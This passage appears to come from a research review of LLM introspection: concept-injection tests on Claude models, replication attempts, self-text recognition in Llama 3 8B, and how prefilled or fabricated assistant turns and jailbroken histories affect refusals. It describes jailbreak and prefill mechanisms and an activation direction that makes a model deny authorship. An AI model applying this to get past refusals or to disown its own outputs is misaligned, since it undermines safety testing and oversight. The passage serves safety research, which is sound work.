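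Lindsey tried 50 pairs of sentences and words on nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1. Planting the concept reduced how often Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 disowned the word, and many of the other models showed a smaller reduction. As a control, Lindsey planted a pattern for an unrelated word to check that the effect depended on the right concept. Planting the right concept after the inserted word also did not have a similar effect, so the model was relying on activations from before the reply.

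The size of the reduction is uncertain. With 50 pairs, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Lindsey also compared the models by their best result over five strengths and many layers, which tends to exaggerate the effect. But the comparison used whichever control had the lower rate of disowning, which tends to make the effect look smaller.

The paper's figure of about 20% comes from a different test, in which Lindsey planted a concept and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. That is how often Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept at the best setting. None of the ordinary Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. The two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms, since planting worked best about two-thirds of the way through Opus 4.1's layers in that test but only slightly over halfway through in the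 test with the inserted word.

Attempts to reproduce the injected-thought test on open-weight models have had mixed results. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that two large models could notice an anomaly but not reliably name the injected concept. *Introspection or entropy?* attributes changes in 14 models' answers to how confident the models already were in answering yes or no.

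*Latent Introspection* (2026) is closer to the inserted-word experiment because it planted concepts only in the stored activations of the first turn. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters denied the injection in its written answers, but there were signs of detection inside the network. When the prompt explained how such introspection could work, sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the inserted-word experiment itself.

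Lindsey interprets that test as the model comparing the inserted word with its earlier prediction. Anthropic suggests that attention might make this comparison but calls this speculation. The planted concept could also have changed what the sentence meant to the model, making "bread" a reasonable response. Lindsey found that the models could still copy the sentence correctly, so the planted concept probably didn't overwrite the words. But a model could copy a sentence about a painting while still associating it with bread.

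A jailbreak prompt might do something similar without any access to the network. If the prompt leads the model to predict that it will comply, an inserted compliant reply would match the earlier activations. After a plain request, those activations would instead predict a refusal, and the inserted reply would conflict with them. A model should then disown a fabricated reply more readily when the jailbreak is missing. No experiment has tested this, although the eight-version design described earlier could.

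### Earlier evidence from Llama 3 8B

The first work on whether models recognise their own writing used finished texts outside a conversation. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, showed the chat version of Llama 3 8B a single text, written either by the model or by a person, and asked whether the model had written it. The chat model did better than chance on three of four collections of texts, with accuracies of 57%, 61% and 66%, while the base model was at chance on all four.

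When the model instead had to choose between its own text and another model's, it succeeded at first largely because the texts differed in length. After Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed them to the same length, it could hardly tell its own writing from that of other chat models. It may have learned to recognize the general style of chat assistants more than its own, which would be little help in detecting a fluent turn it didn't write.

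The model's own texts were usually less surprising to it, but its judgements made little use of this. Their correlation with the relative surprise of the two texts never exceeded 0.16, which fits the later finding that surprise and stated recognition work separately.

Ackerman and Panickssery also found a direction in the network's activations that could be used to make the model claim or deny writing almost any text. The texts that pointed most strongly towards "self" were cheerful and conversational, and those that pointed away were unpleasant or highly technical. A reply with instructions for a crime could be both, so the model might deny writing it even if it had. The researchers suggested using the direction to stop models from accepting fabricated replies as their own, but did not try this.

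### Why relabelling made little difference

*From Simulation to Enaction* found that moving text into the assistant's position made Llama 3.1 70B considerably more certain. This is compatible with a result from Bullwinkel and colleagues, who moved the history of a jailbroken conversation into a user message and found that Llama 3 8B still represented its final reply as almost equally harmful.

The most important reason is probably that they measure different things. The probe that Bullwinkel and colleagues used estimates whether a token belongs to a harmful exchange. A role marker could make the model's next-word prediction more certain without changing that estimate.

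Model size may contribute, since the own-text advantage increased from one size class to the next. A model with 8 billion parameters should therefore show less of it than one with 70 billion. This advantage depends on who wrote the text, however, and the researchers do not report whether the effect of the role marker also grows with size.

The histories were also mild, which left little for the assistant label to make worse. The label might matter more on an openly criminal reply, which is ordinary in a user's quotation but strange as the assistant's own statement.

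Relabelling a reply also leaves its wording unchanged. After preference training, OLMo's predictions were more certain when they came after its own text, even without the assistant's marker. If Llama 3 8B responds in the same way, its replies would keep some of their effect inside a user message. An experiment could show which of these explanations matters by measuring entropy, the harm probe and refusals on the same relabelled conversations, in a small and a large model from one family.

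### From certainty to rule-breaking

None of these experiments measured whether a model that had broken one rule went on to break another. Linking lower entropy to more persistent rule-breaking is an inference, and entropy can't even show whether rule-breaking would become more or less persistent.

Foreign text can raise a model's entropy by the same amount whether it makes the model more or less likely to answer a forbidden request. Suppose that one model answers the next forbidden request 95% of the time after its own compliant reply and 70% of the time after a foreign one, while another answers 5% of the time after its own reply and 30% after a foreign one. Considering only the choice between answering and refusing, entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.61 nats in both models.

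*From Simulation to Enaction* argues that a prefill puts a model in an unfamiliar state, so the model then behaves differently from how it naturally would, which complicates using prefills in safety tests. The evidence supports a difference in certainty, but it comes from harmless conversations and models well behind the current frontier. It doesn't show that a fabricated turn makes a safety test too lenient or too strict.

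Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, used harmful requests to study prefills in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Kwon found that a prefill acts mainly through the first half of a short reply, largely because the model continues the text as it ordinarily would. That favours imitation as an explanation of prefills, but Kwon followed a single reply for about 18 tokens and made no later request.

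To test directly whether surprise affects refusals, a researcher could first compare refusal rates on the next request after genuine and foreign compliant turns. If the rates differed, the researcher could shift the activations over the foreign turn towards the low-surprise pattern, without changing the text, and repeat the request. If the difference disappeared, and the same shift did not change refusals after a harmless history, surprise would be a likely cause of the difference.
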